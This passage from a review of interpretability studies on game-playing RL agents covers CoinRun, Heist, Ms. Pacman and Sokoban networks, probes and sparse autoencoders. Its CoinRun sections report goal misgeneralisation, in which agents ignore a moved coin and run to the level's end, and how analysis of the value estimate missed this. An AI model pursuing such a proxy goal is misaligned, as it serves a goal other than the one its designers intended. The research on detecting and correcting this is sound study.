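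The method works for any output, including the action scores, but Hilton and colleagues concentrated on the value estimate, a choice that mattered when the coin moved.

### Making the agent blind to one object

The editing test was much stronger evidence than the examples. To blind the agent to a feature with direction d, Hilton and colleagues multiplied the weights of the next layer by

P = I − ddᵀ / ‖d‖²,

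so that this layer no longer received anything along d. In the three-channel example, removing (2, 1, 0) turns the activations of a coin into zeros. It also changes those of an enemy from (0, 1, 3) to (−0.4, 0.8, 3), because the two directions overlap. In the real network, where most directions were close to single channels, such side effects should be smaller.

They edited the network once for buzzsaws and once for enemies moving left, ran each version on 10,000 levels, and counted failures by what the agent had hit:

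| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit made the agent about 30 times as likely to fail because of the chosen object. After the second edit, collisions with enemies moving right also rose, which was the only other marked change. This may be because enemies can turn round, but the edited direction may also have carried some information about enemies in general.

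The group did not remove random directions for comparison. However, each edit serves as a control for the other, since general damage to the network would be unlikely to make an agent run into buzzsaws while still dodging enemies as well as before. The test is also better than Soligo and colleagues' test, which disabled modules, because these edits did not alter the output neurons.

The last row of the table shows that the edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. Making buzzsaws invisible raised buzzsaw failures by 31.8 percentage points, while the edit raised them by 12.4, or 39 percent as much. Repeating the edit raised this share to at most about 50 percent before other abilities suffered. The network must have ways of detecting buzzsaws that the named feature does not cover.

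### Varied levels and readable features

When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 fixed levels, they could name few of its features. The agent's value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained. The features behind that estimate responded to irrelevant background objects.

This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, that a network tends to form readable features for one aspect of a game, such as its objects, when the training levels vary enough in that aspect, and only then. With little variety, a network can memorise instead of learning features that apply elsewhere. They did not claim that variety is always enough, since a feature must also be useful for the task. The hypothesis fits the choice of layer. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects, and the readable layer is the one that locates them. The game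 has only a few visual patterns, and features in earlier layers looked like memorised combinations of colours.

To test the hypothesis, they varied the number of training levels across seven values and trained two agents at each value. Two researchers independently judged whether each of eight features consistently responded to the same kind of object and affected the value estimate in a sensible way. The table gives averages calculated from their published data.

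| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged readable | Lowest and highest judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Agents trained on 3,000 levels already completed 90 percent of new ones, but only about a third of their features were readable. Playing new levels well is therefore not enough to make features readable.

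The judgements were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 53 percent of the features readable and the other 9 percent. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on from the smoothness of its value estimate, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven", and one of their results fits it less well. Gradient-based methods for synthesising an image that activates a chosen neuron produced only clouds of colour, and training on randomly generated graphics did not help. The researchers suggest that variety may matter only if the task requires the agent to deal with it.

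The effect of level variety on performance has firmer support than its effect on readability, which has received less scrutiny. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the 16 Procgen games, reports that agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels mastered the first several but did badly when the order was random. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the features of five CoinRun agents, but all of them trained on 10 levels for 1 million steps, so the comparison can't show how more variety would affect readability.

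### Moving the coin

CoinRun's levels vary, but the coin is always at the right end, next to a wall. An agent that looks for the coin therefore earns the same reward in training as one that simply runs right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The network that Hilton and colleagues had published did the same when the group tested it.

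Langosco and colleagues call such a failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new conditions but its behaviour serves a different goal from the one rewarded in training.

The earlier analysis had not revealed this. Hilton and colleagues had found a coin feature that raised the value estimate, so it was natural to conclude that the agent was going for the coin. Editing the coin feature might not have exposed the mistake either, because an agent that can't see the coin but runs right will still reach it on ordinary levels.

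They had noticed the underlying difficulty, though. Some features had contributions with the wrong sign, which they explained with an example. A coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Training doesn't favour either version, but the two give different results when the coin is somewhere else.

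Langosco and colleagues measured the value estimate on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The coin had no discernible effect, while the end of the level raised the estimate a great deal. When they made the end wall permeable, the estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there. The agent instead ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The value estimate depended on the wall, while the actions followed a simpler rule, "move right". Explaining the value estimate therefore does not explain the agent's choices, even though both outputs share the same convolutional layers.

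The coin may have had some influence on the agents' behavior. In Langosco and colleagues' tests, they missed it less often than a policy for which the coin was invisible. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.1 percent of levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a program that cycled randomly between three ways of moving right. With so many levels the gap can't be chance, but the trained agent also survives longer and so passes more coins. In one recorded level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

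### Choosing and testing directions on the same levels

Langosco's group also repeated the factorisation of Hilton and colleagues' network on levels where the coin had been moved. This time no direction represented coins alone. Several combined coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and the coin generally no longer raised the value estimate. The coin feature seemed to have depended on the coin's usual surroundings.

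A commenter on this analysis pointed out that the group had used the changed levels both to select the directions and to measure their contributions. The original coin direction might still have been active and raised the value estimate, but too weakly to be selected. A better test would take the directions from ordinary levels, keep them fixed, and measure their contributions on the changed levels. If the coin direction's contribution fell, the next step would be to check the direction's activity. Lower activity would mean that the layers up to the cut respond differently to a moved coin, while unchanged activity would point to the later layers.

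The same commenter noted that the changed levels came from the Procgen version of the game, which lacks the speed squares that this network had learned to use. Some of the difference may therefore be unrelated to the coin. The commenter still accepted that the agent was heading for the end of the level. Neither objection applies to the experiments with the 950 images and the permeable wall, because those experiments did not rely on selected directions and used agents trained on Procgen.

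### CoinRun after 2021

CoinRun has since become a standard test for goal misgeneralisation, and much of the later work tries to prevent or correct it. Varying the coin's position during training is effective. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2 percent of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. Varying only the level layouts had not been enough, because the agent could exploit the coin's position.

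In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why rare exceptions may not be enough in general. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of training levels has a moved coin, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most α on average. With α = 0.02, training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible return may produce such an agent. They propose selecting levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return on that level. Levels with a moved coin have high regret for an agent that ignores it, so the agent trains on them more often until it learns to pursue the coin. In grid worlds this made agents more robust, though not in every case. The method requires a designer who can generate such levels and reward the agent correctly on them.

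Armstrong and colleagues raised the success rate to 71.7 percent without rewards from the changed levels. Their program took 50 such levels as input and produced two possible explanations of what the reward was for, and a person picked the right one. The program is proprietary and some of the researchers work for the company behind it, so the result needs independent confirmation.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a standard agent ask a better-trained one for help when it was uncertain. The standard agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. The researchers then trained two programs to decide when to ask. The first received the game's images and asked in 11.4 percent of steps with a coin present and never without one. The second received the activations of the agent's penultimate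 layer and asked in 6.1 percent of steps with a coin and 13.4 percent without. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The second program's requests varied with the coin, perhaps because they tended to come near ledges, and a program can also fail to use information that its input contains. The result is also consistent with the coin feature that Hilton and colleagues found, since the third convolutional layer could detect coins and later layers could discard the information. Linear probes for the coin at every layer, trained and tested on separate sets of levels with moved coins, would show whether and where that happens.

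## The Heist agent: sparse autoencoders on shared channels

Most of the directions that Hilton and colleagues found in the CoinRun agent consisted almost entirely of one channel, as if each kind of object had its own channel. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found something similar in an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. For a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, a student tried to extend their result to Heist, a game with several objects to collect, and found that the objects share channels. The student then trained sparse autoencoders to see whether they would separate the objects.

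### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained the maze agent, a mouse, in mazes where the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner fork at some square, and predicted the mouse's choice from three distances. Their predictions were right in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese". One useful predictor was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, even though the mouse can't walk through walls and only the number of steps matters for reaching the cheese.

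The network has 15 convolutional layers. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers compared these grids as the cheese moved and picked out 11 channels whose positive activations followed it. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, inspected early layers of a maze agent from the same source and saw channels for walls, paths and the mouse, but none specifically for the cheese.

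Mini and colleagues tested the 11 channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, a swap between mazes with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Over 200 mazes, such a swap changed the most probable action at the fork in 11 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent when the other maze had the cheese elsewhere. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's position, but also something else.

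They also ran a random control, measuring the average change in action probabilities over all free squares of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| the 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese's position changed, but the difference was small, and the researchers call the result somewhat weaker than expected. Averaging over all squares probably dilutes the effect, since most squares in a maze offer only one sensible way forward.

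The best-known experiment changed a single number. Setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often made the mouse walk to the matching part of the maze. To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn and computed

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t),

where p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities of the t correct steps to that square. In 13-by-13 mazes the average was 0.647 for channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are typical probabilities per step, so they don't mean that the mouse arrives in 65 or 70 percent of attempts. At 0.647 per step, it would walk a ten-step path without a single wrong or idle move about 1.3 percent of the time, though it can lose a step and still arrive. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

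Adding and subtracting the same vector did not have opposite effects. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations on a maze without cheese from its activations on the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and in many mazes had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top-right corner attracted the mouse to that corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Knowing what a vector corresponds to was therefore not enough to predict the effects of both adding and subtracting it.

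### Four objects at one location

In Heist, the agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red. Each key opens a lock, and a gem is behind the last one. The thesis uses a network with five convolutional layers, a design that follows the CoinRun study, trained for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels. The agent earned an average reward of 9.99 out of 10. When no locks blocked the gem, it still went to the blue key first about 93 percent of the time.

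To find out how the network tells the objects apart, the author built a T-shaped maze and recorded one walk through it. At every step, the network received four versions of the image, identical except for the object at the end of one arm: a blue key, green key, red key or gem. The author averaged each channel's activations over all its positions. The same channels were active for every object, but at different levels. The correlation between activations for different objects averaged 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in the later layer conv4a. The author concluded that the network encodes an object's identity in how strongly shared channels respond.

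These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because nearly everything in the four images is the same, so we should expect high correlations under either kind of coding. Suppose a channel responds to walls and to the blue key, but to no other object. Over three steps its average might be 5, 6 and 8 with the green key in place, and 7, 8 and 10 with the blue key. The correlation is exactly 1, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation, yet the channel detects only the blue key among the four objects. A fifth version of the image with nothing at the end of the arm would show which objects move a channel away from its level for an empty floor.

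The contrast with the maze agent is also less sharp than it looks. Cheese was the only thing to collect in that maze, so it could not show whether a cheese channel also responds to keys. The two networks also differ in depth and width. The thesis examines one game and mostly one checkpoint of one agent. At other checkpoints, the general pattern remained, but individual channels changed in detail.

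### Adding the same number everywhere

If the level of activation encodes the target, shifting the level should change the target. The author tested this by adding the same number to every activation in a layer, using a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm.

| Layer | Number added | Object | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | green key | 94% |
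| conv4a | −5.8 | red key | 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | gem | 12% |

The gem was hardest to reach from the later layers, at 3 percent in conv4a, and easiest from the first, conv1a, at 50 percent.

Adding a constant to the raw output of a convolutional layer is the same as raising the bias of all its channels by that constant. This shift contains no information about where the green key is, yet the agent still found the key in whichever arm it lay. The network must therefore already compute routes to several objects, and the shift changes which route the agent follows. This is a stronger result than getting the agent to the key with an edit that marks a place on the map.

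It is less clear that the shift works through the code the author proposes. Activation levels rise during an episode as the agent collects objects, so a positive shift might imitate a later stage, when green is the next target. But then a larger positive shift should select red, the target after green, whereas in conv4a a negative shift selected red. The author has no firm explanation and suggests some kind of wraparound. The values in the table also come from a sweep over many shifts, and no one could have predicted which value would select which object. An agent with several competing targets might switch between them under many kinds of disturbance, so a useful control would be random shifts that match the original in size but differ across channels.

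### Setting parts of the map to zero

The author next looked at where in the image the levels change. In channel 18 of conv4a, strongly negative activations covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the activations around that object moved close to zero, and over one episode the channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8. The thesis calls this spatial gating, meaning that negative values mark regions where the agent still has something to do.

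To test the idea, the author zeroed the activations in three arms of the cross maze. The walls and objects stayed the same, but the agent went to the remaining arm in every trial. When the author shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed regions, regardless of which objects were there. The author then removed channels from the edit one by one as long as the edit still worked, which left 13 of the layer's 32 channels. Removing one more could lower the success rate by up to 25 percent.

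Zero is a value these channels take in ordinary play, so this test is more convincing than edits with extreme values. It shows that the agent needs activations in a region to go there, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the negative marks. Setting a region to zero also erases its positive activations, including any that the later layers use to detect a path or a key, and the agent might avoid the region for that reason alone. If a ReLU follows the layer, it already replaces negative values with zero, so raising them to zero by hand would have no effect. Zeroing only the negative values in one run and only the positive values in another could separate the two explanations.

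### What the probes found in each layer

The author also trained linear probes on each layer to predict which object the agent is currently after and which direction it should move.

| Layer | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current object | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

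The thesis describes two phases, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers (fc) turn it into a movement. The middle columns fit this account, although direction was already about as readable in conv3a as in fc1. The order of the keys is fixed, so a probe can predict the target from which keys are still on the screen, and the high scores for the object therefore don't show that the network represents a target as such.

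The lowest scores are hard to trust. In conv1a, five single channels identified the blue key with over 90 percent accuracy, five the red key and three the gem. A probe with access to the whole layer could have used those channels, so its 20 percent score suggests that its training failed. Alternatively, the 90 percent may count only images with the blue key as the target, in which case a probe that always answers "blue" would get a perfect score. In fc3, both scores are at chance level, but an agent that masters the game must still encode the direction in any layer from which it computes its actions.

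### Sparse autoencoders that changed nothing

A channel that responds to several objects may be a poor unit of analysis. If the network stores "blue key" and "green key" as two overlapping mixtures of channels, each channel will respond to both, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might recover the mixtures as separate latents. The author expected this.

The author trained five SAEs on each of two layers, conv3a and conv4a. Each SAE had four times as many latents as channels (128 for 32). The SAEs used 1-by-1 convolutions, so the same dictionary rewrites the channel values at each position separately. An L1 penalty, increased gradually at the start of training, kept the codes sparse.

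The sparse autoencoders were excellent by the usual measures. They explained nearly all the variance, and when their reconstructions replaced the original activations, the agent performed at 99.6 percent of its original level for conv4a and 102 percent for conv3a. (The extra 2 percent is probably chance.) But the latents looked just like the channels. Their activation levels also changed with the stage of the game, and the author found none that were specific to a single object.

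The author tested for object-specific latents with a patching experiment. In a maze with the four objects at the ends of different arms, the author set one latent to a chosen value at one location and recorded which object the agent went for. Single latents could redirect the agent to several objects, depending on the value, and so could single channels. The author took this as confirmation that the sharing is a property of the network and not a result of looking at the wrong units.

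The author points out, however, that most of the successful patches used values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. A latent that responds only to the blue key in ordinary play could still send the agent elsewhere when set to a value it never normally reaches. Recording which objects activate a latent in unedited games would be a better way to find out what it represents.

### Could these autoencoders have separated the objects?

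The negative result supports the author's conclusion only if the SAEs would have found separate objects if there were any. There are two reasons for doubt, with opposite implications.

One possibility is that the SAEs copied the channels. With 128 latents for 32 channels, an SAE can use 64 latents to give each channel one for its positive values and one for its negative values. This reconstructs everything perfectly, passes the splicing test and reproduces every property of the channels, including the sharing. Only the sparsity penalty pushes training away from this solution. A strong L1 penalty shrinks the latents and leaves a visible error, so an SAE that explains nearly 100 percent of the variance may have had a weak penalty. The number of latents active at a typical position would help show whether the SAEs copied the channels. Training five SAEs with the same settings doesn't help, because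 they would all share the same weakness. Roy and colleagues had already shown with image autoencoders that reconstruction can stay equally good while the number of specialised neurons changes a great deal.

The other possible reason is that the author is right about how the network encodes the objects, and no SAE of this type can separate objects encoded that way. An SAE describes activations as a sum of a few directions with non-negative weights, an assumption that *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) sets out for language models. Suppose the blue, green and red keys produce the same direction at strengths 1, 2 and 3. A latent computes ReLU(e·s + b), where s is the strength and e and b are learned numbers. To be active for green but not for blue, it has to increase with s, which makes it even more active for red, so no latent can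 be active only for green, however large the dictionary is.

But objects that activate "the same channels at different strengths" can still have different directions in activation space. Suppose two channels have activations (z₁, z₂) of (2, 1) for a blue key and (1, 2) for a green key. An SAE can separate the keys with one latent that computes 2z₁ − z₂, which is 3 for blue and 0 for green, and another that computes 2z₂ − z₁, which is 0 for blue and 3 for green.

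To find out which case applies, one could record the 32 channel values at each object's position, subtract the values for an empty floor, and compare the proportions between objects. If the proportions are equal, the network encodes identity by strength alone and the SAEs had nothing to separate. Otherwise, the SAEs missed a distinction that a larger dictionary or a stronger penalty might recover. One could also add artificial object directions to the recorded activations and see whether an SAE with the same settings finds them. Without such a check, the sharing remains plausible, but the SAEs add little to the evidence for it. They do show how uninformative a splicing score can be, since they achieved a near-perfect one without revealing any new structure.

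### Levels that change during an episode

The author found the gating pattern by plotting each channel's average activation over whole episodes and noticing that it jumped when the agent collected something. The author had already used probes and SAEs to identify which channels respond to which objects, but these didn't reveal the shifts because they were applied to single observations. The author recommends re-examining other supposedly well-understood networks with simple plots like these.

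This is good advice, though it concerns how people use SAEs more than what SAEs can represent, since one can plot latents over an episode as easily as channels. A jump in such a plot doesn't by itself show gating. In a network without memory, like the CoinRun design, every jump must come from a change in the image, such as a missing key or an open lock. Any channel that responds to keys, with either sign, will jump when a key vanishes. The negative areas are more specific evidence for gating because they follow the paths the agent still has to take.

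### A Ms. Pacman agent with mostly dead latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, student researcher Coleman DuPlessie also trained an SAE on a convolutional agent, a small DQN that plays Ms. Pacman. He chose its last hidden layer, which has 512 units and no spatial positions, and used 2,048 latents, of which a top-k rule keeps 50 active. The network only computes weighted sums after this layer, so he could directly calculate each latent's effect on the nine action values.

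DuPlessie describes two latents that he could interpret. Latent 55 is active in 1.05 percent of frames, when Ms. Pacman is moving left along the bottom of the screen, and favours going up or straight on over turning back. Latent 1410 is active in 2.39 percent of frames, when she is losing her last life. The game ignores the player's moves at that point, so he argues that the network learned a concept that doesn't help it play. The network may not have learned the concept, though, because the screen looks distinctive at that moment, and even a network with random weights can respond distinctively to an unusual image.

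About 80 percent of the latents never activated in 1,000 test games. The roughly 410 live ones are fewer than the layer's 512 units, so the SAE provides no evidence that the layer holds more features than it has units. With 50 active at a time, an average live latent is on in about 12 percent of frames. DuPlessie considers latents active in more than 10 percent of frames unlikely to be interpretable, and his two examples are much sparser than the average. He didn't run the agent on the SAE's reconstruction or change a latent during play, so it is unknown whether the SAE preserved what the agent needs.

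A follow-up, *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026), reports that the most effective networks tend to give SAEs with a consistent number of dead latents. DuPlessie suggests that the number of live latents may approach the "true" number of features the task requires. But the work on language models showed that the training method also affects how many latents die, so the count would have to stay consistent when the method changes before anyone could treat it as a property of the game.

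## The Sokoban agent: plans read from channels, probes and sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Heist and Ms. Pacman are hard to judge because nobody knew what they should have found. An agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban allows a better comparison. Researchers have read its activations with linear probes, with SAEs, and one channel at a time, and some then traced how its weights build a plan.

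### A puzzle and a network without a planner

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 board surrounded by a wall. The agent earns 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

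Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the agent's network, the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). They deliberately built in no planning procedure and relied on the network learning one during training. Training is model-free, meaning the agent has no program for predicting the effects of its actions and learns only from reward.

The network's memory has the same layout as the board. The version discussed here has three layers with 32 channels each, so every square has 96 memory values of its own, called h. Each layer also keeps a second grid of the same size, the cell state c. At every update, a layer computes

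c ← f · c + i · j
h = o · tanh(c)

The four gates f, i, j and o are also grids. The layer computes them with small convolutions over the encoded screen, the output of the layer below and its own previous h. Each product combines numbers from the same channel and square. One run through the three layers is called a tick. The network runs three ticks for every move, so information passes through nine layer updates before the agent acts.

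Researchers suspected the DRC of planning because it learned from relatively little data, handled more boxes than it had seen in training, and rivalled agents that search with an explicit model of the game. It also did better with more time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and found that giving it six extra "thinking steps" on the first screen before it moved raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved from 76.6 to 81.3 percent. However, a network using elaborate rules of thumb might behave the same way, so other researchers examined the network's internals.

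### Where each box will go next

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC for 250 million steps and probed it for two concepts, each defined separately for every square:

- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square, or "never".
- **Agent approach direction:** the side from which the agent will next step onto this square, or "never".

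Both labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode had ended. A probe that could predict them from the activations at an early step would be reading something like a plan.

The smaller probe received only the 32 cell-state values of one layer at one square and had 160 weights. A larger one received a 3-by-3 patch. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. Because the answer for most squares is "never", they did not measure accuracy. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a probe's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that it finds):

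F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the five classes. If 90 percent of squares are "never", a probe that always predicts "never" has 90 percent accuracy but a macro F1 of only 19 percent, because its F1 score is zero for all four directions.

Probes on the network's activations did far better than baseline probes on the raw observation. A larger input patch greatly improved the baseline probes but barely improved the activation probes, so the network evidently stores each piece of the plan at the square it concerns. The scores varied little between layers.

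The baseline is weak, though, because a linear probe that receives only the contents of a single square has no information about where the walls and targets are. Beating it shows that the network brings information from elsewhere to that square, but an untrained network's convolutions also do this to some extent. Bush and colleagues also saved the agent every million steps during the first 50 million and found that versions with higher probe scores gained more from thinking time. This correlation is only supporting evidence, because many things improve together during training.

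### How the plan forms

Decoding every square gives a board full of arrows. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks, and found that the arrows increasingly matched its later behaviour. Chains of arrows grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, until they met.

Some chains changed before the plan was finished. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a corridor where it would have blocked the agent's access to another box and target, but within a few ticks they switched to a longer route. In other levels, two chains led to the same target, and then one moved to a different target. Chains formed even after the researchers removed the agent from the board. On some of these boards the finished plan later disappeared, and nobody has explained why.

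Bush and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. But they chose the examples by hand, mostly from levels they had built to make plans easy to see. The examples show that the agent can revise a plan, but not how often it does so or whether it compares the consequences of the alternatives.

### Writing a different plan into the activations

Bush and colleagues changed the arrows to test whether they affect behaviour. A probe has one weight vector for each class. Adding the vector for "right" to a square's activations should make the network treat that square as "right".

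The researchers built 25 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it can push the last box to its target by a short or a long route. Rotating and mirroring these gave 200 levels of each kind. Without interference, the agent takes the short route. The edit added "never" to squares on the short route and a single arrow at the start of the long one. It counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The control used vectors of similar size from randomly initialised probes.

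| Layer edited | Walking: probe vectors | Walking: random vectors | Pushing: probe vectors | Pushing: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the control, random vectors sent the agent the long way in about 30 percent of attempts in most columns. Results varied widely among the five random probes, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The 56 percent success rate in the first layer is therefore modest evidence, but the third layer's 80.6 percent, against 4.1 percent for the control, is strong evidence.

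The edit marked only the first square of the long route, so the network had to compute the remaining moves itself. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded arrows then ran along the whole route. This is better evidence for a plan than a change to a single move would be.

### Ordinary levels and walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on hard levels from the standard collection. Their probes received h and c from all three layers (192 numbers per square) and had F1 scores of 86.4 percent for box directions and 72.3 percent for agent directions. The box probe predicted more than 90 percent of box moves 50 steps ahead.

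They changed the activations z by the smallest amount that raises the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set level α:

z′ = z + p · max(0, α − z · p) / ‖p‖²,

where p is the probe's weight vector for that direction. They also set the scores of the other directions to zero. The edit changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3 percent of cases. The network tended to resist moves that would have ruined the level, such as pushing a box against a wall that it later had to leave. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked, the rate was 82.5 percent. For the agent's own direction, the corresponding rates were only 7.1 and 20.7 percent.

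In the experiments by Bush and colleagues, changing the agent's route had worked better than changing a box's route. This is probably because the agent in their levels was walking towards the boxes and not yet pushing anything, whereas in a hard level the plan for the boxes largely determines where the agent has to go.

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though this loses reward, and the box probe also helped to explain why. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles in medium-difficulty levels, most of which began in the first five steps. On the hard levels, the probe's F1 was 51 percent at the start of a cycle, compared with 68 percent at matched times outside cycles, and it then rose faster than usual. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early cycles. The circling therefore seems to give the network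 time to finish its plan.

### Sparse autoencoders against single channels

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained SAEs on the same network, which allows a direct comparison. Each SAE took the 32 values of h at one square and reconstructed them from a dictionary of 512 to 2,048 latents, using a top-k rule that kept between 4 and 16 active. The researchers kept SAEs that explained more than 90 percent of the variance and had latents they could interpret by eye.

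Every interpretable latent found in the sparse autoencoders corresponded to a single channel. The table gives F1 scores for the last layer and omits the move "up", which the averages below include.

| Feature | Single channel | SAE latent | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| target | 97.8% | 98.0% | – |
| target or box not yet solved | 92.8% | 90.7% | – |
| target with a box on it | 93.0% | 91.6% | – |
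| next move: down | 88.7% | 87.6% | 91.9% |
| next move: left | 85.1% | 76.2% | 85.0% |
| next move: right | 91.7% | 85.8% | 92.2% |

The SAE latents scored 5.9 percentage points lower than the channels on average over the four moves. Linear probes, which can combine all the channels, did about as well as single channels. The latents scored lower mainly because of their recall. The latent for "left" had higher precision than the channel (96.1 percent against 85.5 percent) but lower recall (63.2 percent against 84.6 percent). The top-k rule may be partly responsible, because it sets a latent to zero whenever enough others are stronger.

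Sparse coding is useful when a network stores quantities along directions that don't line up with its channels, or stores more quantities than it has channels. The DRC's architecture creates little pressure toward either during training. Its gates multiply each channel separately, so the network can strengthen "up" and suppress "down" most easily if the two have separate channels. A channel also only has to represent what will happen at a square, because the activation's position in the grid already identifies the square.

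The part of the network that encodes the screen, by contrast, has two convolutional layers with nothing non-linear between them, so mixing quantities across channels there does no harm. Researchers could not interpret the layers' weights separately and had to multiply the layers together first.

This kind of architecture makes separate channels likely but can't guarantee them. The Heist agent's SAEs also resembled its channels, but those channels seemed to respond to several objects. The Sokoban comparison also covers only features that someone recognised by eye. The latents that Taufeeque and colleagues list represent targets and next moves, but not later box pushes. Someone who had only those latents would know where the boxes should end up and what the agent will do next, but not the route in between.

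### Channels that store the route

The route was in the channels as well. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of the same network and sorted them into groups:

| Group | Channels | What they represent at a square |
|---|---|---|
| box movement | 20 | the direction in which a box will leave it |
| agent movement | 10 | the direction in which the agent will leave it |
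| combined path | 29 | a mixture of two or more directions |
| next move, local | 4 | the agent's next move, at the agent's square |
| next move, pooled | 4 | the agent's next move, repeated on every square |
| objects | 8 | mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| no label | 21 | unclear |

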